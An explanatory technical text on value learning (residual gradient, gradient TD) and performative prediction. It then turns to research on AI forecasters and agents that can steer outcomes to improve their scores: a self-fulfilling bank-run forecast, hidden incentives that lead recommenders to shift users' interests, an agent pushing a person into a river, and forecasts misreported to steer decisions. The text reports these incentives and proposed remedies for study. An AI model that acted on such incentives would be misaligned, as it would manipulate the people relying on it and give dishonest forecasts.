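Leemon Baird proposed descending the squared Bellman error in 1995 under the name "residual gradient". Its appeal is stability. In the off-policy example with values w and 2w, where every reward is 0 and both states come up equally often, TD learning pushes the weight away from the correct answer at a rate of 0.2w. The TD errors are 0.8w and −0.2w, so the residual gradient changes w at the rate

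−(0.64 + 0.04)w/2 = −0.34w,

and the weight shrinks to 0. Every transition in this example is deterministic, so one sample is enough. Baird also suggested mixing the two updates to keep some of TD learning's speed. In this case, the weight shrinks if the residual gradient makes up more than 37% of the mixture.

The residual gradient can be very slow. For a single state that leads back to itself, with a discount of 0.9, a TD step of size 1 removes 10% of the remaining error. The residual gradient multiplies that error by 0.1 twice, once in δ and once in ∇δ, so it removes 1% with the same step size.

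Double sampling doesn't help when the program can't tell states apart. If A is split into A₁, which always leads to B, and A₂, which always leads to C, and both have the same features, they must share a value. No transition is random any more, so a second sample would be identical to the first. The squared Bellman error is now the same expression as the squared TD error above, with its minimum at ¾ for B and ¼ for C. TD learning still finds 1 for B, 0 for C and ½ for the shared value.

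In this version, a program with access only to the features receives the same data whether A is one state or two, but different values minimise the squared Bellman error in the two cases. The program therefore cannot determine which values minimise the error, however much of this data it receives.

### Gradient temporal-difference methods

From 2008 onwards, Sutton, Szepesvári, Maei and colleagues developed methods that descend an explicit objective with its minimum where TD learning comes to rest. They count only the part of the average TD error that the features can represent. For a linear value function with features φ, let b = E[δφ] and C = E[φφᵀ]. The objective is

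½ bᵀC⁻¹b,

half the squared projected Bellman error. It is zero exactly when b is zero, which is also the condition for the average TD update to stop. In the example with A, B and C, its minimum is at the true values, whether A is one state or two.

The gradient is again a product of averages, but it doesn't require a second sample from the same state. The program learns an extra set of weights, h, that predicts the TD error from the features. At their best values, these weights equal C⁻¹b, so they supply one of the averages from past experience. Each new transition supplies the other, and one version of the method changes the value weights in the direction

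(φ − γφ′)(φᵀh),

where φ′ holds the next state's features and γ is the discount.

In the example with values w and 2w, b is 0.2w and C is 2.5, so the best h is 0.08w. The average of φ(φ − γφ′) is −0.2, so w changes at the rate −0.016w. The weight therefore shrinks to 0, whereas TD learning makes it grow. But it shrinks about 20 times more slowly than under the residual gradient, even when h is already at its best value.

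These methods have an explicit objective, but their combined update is still not the gradient of one. We can write the objective as the maximum over h of

bᵀh − ½hᵀCh.

The value weights descend on this expression while h ascends it, which makes a two-player game like the one in gradient reversal. The cross-derivatives have opposite signs, so the combined update fails the symmetry test. If h maximises the expression, the envelope argument applies, and the value weights follow the true gradient.

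With neural networks, a second network or an extra output takes the place of h. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* (Elelimy, Daley and colleagues, 2025) extended the objective to learn from rewards several steps ahead. Its methods outperformed PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, on simulated robots, and StreamQ, a recent form of Q-learning, on miniature Atari games. Gradient TD methods can therefore work in deep networks, though these benchmarks are fairly small. Simpler ways of stabilising the semi-gradient also exist, such as target networks and the layer normalisation in PQN.

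The choice in value learning depends on the data. If transitions are deterministic and the network can represent the true values, the residual gradient has the right minimum, and its only drawback is that it is slow. With random transitions or indistinguishable states, its minimum can be wrong, and TD learning is the better choice as long as it is stable. Gradient TD methods are most useful when TD learning is unstable, as it can be with off-policy data, but they need a second set of weights and often learn more slowly.

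## What a predictor aims at when its predictions change the outcome

Gradient descent on the squared TD error lowers the loss partly by making the estimated values of possible next states more similar. This doesn't change the states themselves, but a forecast can change the event it predicts if people act on it. A warning that a bank may fail, for example, can help cause the failure by making customers withdraw their money. A forecasting program can then lower its loss by describing the event more accurately or by making the event easier to predict. The gradient used in training determines which of these is rewarded.

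Machine-learning researchers call a prediction "performative" if it influences what it predicts. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. In 1954, Simon, and also Grunberg and Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that accurate forecasts can still exist.

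### A forecast that influences its own event

Suppose an event has probability q = 0.2 + 0.6p when the published forecast is p. The loss is the squared error, or Brier score, (y − p)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Its average is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the error of the forecast. The second is the uncertainty of the event, which is greatest at q = 0.5. If the forecast couldn't affect q, only the first term would matter and the best forecast would be p = q. Here both terms depend on p, and the average loss works out as 0.25 − 0.2(p − 0.5)²:

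| Forecast | Probability of the event | Error | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Differentiating through the forecast's influence on q gives the slope −0.4(p − 0.5), so descent pushes the forecast away from 0.5 until it reaches 0 or 1. The forecast is then wrong by 0.2, but the event has become more predictable. With a stop-gradient on q, the slope is 2(p − q) = 0.8(p − 0.5), and descent moves the forecast to 0.5 from either side. That forecast is accurate, but its average loss is the highest of any forecast. In this example, the stop-gradient update is gradient ascent on the average loss at twice the usual rate.

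Ordinary training on recorded outcomes has the same effect as an explicit stop-gradient. The library receives y as a plain number, so it can't differentiate through readers' reactions to the forecast. To restore the missing part of the gradient, a programmer would have to add a score-function term, whose average is the 0.6(1 − 2p) that the stop-gradient removes.

### Stable and optimal predictions

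In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave the two results general names. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that arise once people use it. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively stable if, on the data that arise from its use, no other model would have a lower average loss. In the example, 0 and 1 are optimal and 0.5 is stable.

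The stable and optimal forecasts usually differ even when the forecast only weakly influences the outcome. If a forecast of p gives the event a probability of q = 0.6 + 0.2p (a special case of an example in the same paper), the stable forecast is 75%, which is correct. The optimal forecast is 83%, but it gives the event a probability of only 77%.

Many organisations deal with changing data by retraining. They deploy a model, collect new data, fit the best model to those data, and repeat. In the first example, each round replaces the forecast p with 0.2 + 0.6p. If the first forecast is 0, the next three are 0.2, 0.32 and 0.392, and each round removes 40% of the remaining distance to 0.5. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable model if the loss is smooth and curved enough and the data respond weakly enough to the model. For squared error, this means that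 a change in the forecast must change the probability by a smaller amount.

They also bounded the distance between stable and optimal models. In the first example, the bound is 0.6 and the actual distance is 0.5, so a stable model can satisfy the theorem and still have the highest performative risk. The theorem is reassuring only when predictions influence the outcome much more weakly than in this example.

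Retraining can also fail to settle on a forecast. Suppose the event is certain when the forecast is below 50% and impossible otherwise. No single forecast is stable, so retraining alternates between 0% and 100%. Perdomo's 2025 paper shows that a program can still pass demanding tests of accuracy if it randomises its forecasts, however abruptly the outcome responds. Here it could announce 49% or 50% with equal probability. The event would then happen half the time, close to the average forecast of 49.5%, although someone who knew the threshold could predict every outcome from the announced forecast. The paper also proves that a forecaster can pass such tests while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

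Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, therefore argue for minimising the performative risk directly, and identify conditions under which it is convex and so easier to minimise. Minimising it makes sense if the loss measures what the decision-maker cares about, such as the cost of bad loans. It is harder to defend when the loss measures only predictive accuracy and the model can improve its accuracy by changing people. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that firms with enough of this influence can steer populations towards more profitable outcomes.

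### What scoring rules reward

A strictly proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the best expected score only for reporting its true belief. The Brier score has this property when forecasts don't affect events. As *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes, most work on scoring rules assumes that forecasts have no such effect, and McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

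*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens without it. The paper is concerned with "oracle AI", a proposal to keep powerful systems safe by having them only answer questions. It calls a forecast a fixed point if the forecast matches what the forecaster believes after publishing it. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases with a single fixed point where some other forecast scores better. If the forecast's influence on the outcome is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it lies at the edge of the allowed range.

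They also showed that, under the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast of a yes-or-no event is wrong by at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from 50%. Substantial errors were common in simulations with five possible outcomes and random linear influence.

For yes-or-no events, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as we like. But any such rule must penalise the same mistake vastly more at some probabilities than at others, which would make it hard to use for training. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error.

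Stop-gradient solves the accuracy problem in a different way. Treating the belief as fixed while choosing the forecast makes a forecast performatively stable exactly when it is a fixed point. For a yes-or-no event, the gradient of the score becomes

g′(p)(f(p) − p),

where f(p) is the probability after publication and g′(p) is a positive factor set by the scoring rule (2 for the Brier score). The update therefore always moves the forecast towards the current probability. Treutlein and Hudson, in an earlier forum post that became an appendix to the paper, proved that small steps converge to a nearby fixed point if f has a slope below 1 there. Full retraining also needs the slope to be above −1. If publishing a higher forecast lowers the probability by 1.5 times as much, retraining overshoots further each time, but small steps still settle.

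### Two accurate forecasts of a bank run

An accurate forecast can still be harmful. In an example by Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

which has three fixed points. The last row of this table is the forecast with the lowest Brier loss:

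| Forecast of a run | Probability of a run | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A program that differentiates through its predictions' effect on the outcome and finds the global minimum will predict a bank run with certainty and make one almost certain. With a stop-gradient, the update is not directed towards or away from a run, and the result depends on the starting point. Training that starts below 60% ends at 10%, while training that starts above it ends at 90%.

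Treutlein and Hudson prefer the stop-gradient because its forecasts are honest, so people can base decisions on them, and because the system doesn't choose among fixed points to serve a goal of its own. Designers could also try to use it only on questions with a single, safe fixed point.

They also acknowledge the danger that a system may influence outcomes while looking for a fixed point. If it searches for any forecast that will come true, the 90% forecast is as good an answer as the 10% one, and the order of the search could decide whether the bank fails. They conclude that the safest oracles would predict only things they can't influence.

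Researchers also disagree about what a system does after training. Treutlein and Hudson suggest that a system trained only on historical data may never learn to steer outcomes, because steering brings no advantage on data it can't change. But Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, points out that such a system might generalise differently once it knows that its forecasts have effects. A model that has learned to search by comparing the expected scores of possible forecasts could also steer, even if no gradient had ever passed through the outcome. The convergence proofs describe only how training changes a forecast, so they can't establish what a complicated network has learned to pursue.

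### Hidden incentives to shift the data

Even during training, a stop-gradient in one place may not be enough to prevent steering. Oesterheld and colleagues note that policy gradients reintroduce it, because they reinforce whichever forecasts scored well after publication. In the first example, a program that samples forecasts of 0 and 0.5 would have an average loss of 0.20 for the first and 0.25 for the second, so it would learn to announce 0. Q-learning over possible forecasts would reach the same result.

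Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this problem experimentally in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive present if a behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner acts as though the incentive weren't there. Changing the training procedure can reveal a hidden incentive even if the loss stays the same.

The paper's main example is population-based training, which trains many models in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In the forecasting example, each model's stopped gradient would move its prediction towards 0.5, but selection would favour the models with predictions furthest from 0.5, because those models have lower losses.

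In the first of two small tests, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes the randomness of the other at the next step. With ordinary gradient descent, the program learned to predict zero for both. With population-based training, large populations often learned to accept a higher loss now in return for a lower one later.

In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. Cooperating lowers its immediate reward by 0.5 and raises its reward at the next step by 1. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so the agent was supposed to consider only its immediate reward and therefore defect. Training with the score-function estimator alone produced defection, but adding population-based training often produced cooperation. Replacing the population with an outer learning loop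 that added up rewards over several steps had a similar effect.

Q-learning sometimes failed this test even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because the agent mostly repeats its previous action, its estimate of an action's value also includes the reward that the previous action caused. A discount of 0 therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent ignores the future.

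As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step so that another learner benefits from its influence. In both tests, this brought the results close to those of ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% in some cases with ten learners and selection at every step.

They then simulated a news recommender whose users became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. Population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training. It also changed the users' interests and the mix of users more, but only above about 60% accuracy; at low accuracy it changed them less. This suggests that a learner has to be fairly capable before it can exploit the incentive. Context swapping didn't work well here. Because the simulated users were designed to change, the experiment shows how training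 can amplify such changes but doesn't measure how strongly real recommenders affect people.

### Ignoring chosen causal paths

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, extend the idea behind stop-gradient to an agent's effects on the world. (This is Sebastian Farquhar, not the Farquhar of Loaded DiCE.) They call part of the environment "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. People's political beliefs might be an example. Their objective counts an action's effects on the reward, except those that pass through the delicate part. To compute it, the program replaces the delicate part with the state it would have had under some default action.

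In the simplest test, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. The path-specific agent evaluates the short path as if the person were still standing there, so it takes the long one. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the path-specific agent takes the short path. It still responds to the delicate state, which here is the person's position, but has no incentive to change it.

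The choice of default affects how accurate the forecast is. If the default in the first example is a forecast of 0, the event has a probability of 0.2 under that default, so the path-specific objective favours announcing 0.2. But publishing 0.2 raises the probability to 0.32. The program has no incentive to steer, but its forecast would be correct only if it had announced 0. Using the program's current forecast as the default gives the stop-gradient update, which moves the forecast step by step until it reaches 0.5, where it matches the event's probability.

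Farquhar and colleagues also tested their objective on a version of Krueger and colleagues' recommender, with 100 random seeds. The objective slowed the drift in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it. Some drift remained under every method, and even random recommendations caused some, because users in this simulation always became more interested in what they saw.

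Removing an incentive therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. If the articles a user finds most interesting also radicalise them, an accurate recommender will do harm even with no incentive to change the user's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues note that earlier methods of this kind implicitly assume stability too, and that stability is hard to prove.

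### Forecasts for each possible decision

If a forecast affects an event only through someone's decision, the program can forecast the outcome of each option separately. The forecasts then don't change how likely a given option is to turn out well, but they can still influence which option the person chooses. Hudson describes an example by Othman and Sandholm in which one option has a 50% chance of a good outcome and another has a 25% chance. Under the logarithmic score, honest forecasts lead the decision-maker to choose the first option, and the program scores −0.69 on average. If the program instead gives the first option only a 20% chance, the decision-maker chooses the second, and the program scores −0.56 on average because the second option's outcome is more predictable.

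Hudson's remedy is to use at least two forecasters and subtract the others' average score from each one's own. Steering the decision towards a predictable option would raise everyone's score equally, so no forecaster gains from it, but a forecaster does gain by correcting a rival's false forecast. Hudson proves that the decision-maker then ends up with the best option in every equilibrium. In toy-environment experiments, training with this score prevented manipulation. It also removed manipulation that models had already learned, faster and more completely than just taking away the original incentive. The main proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities.
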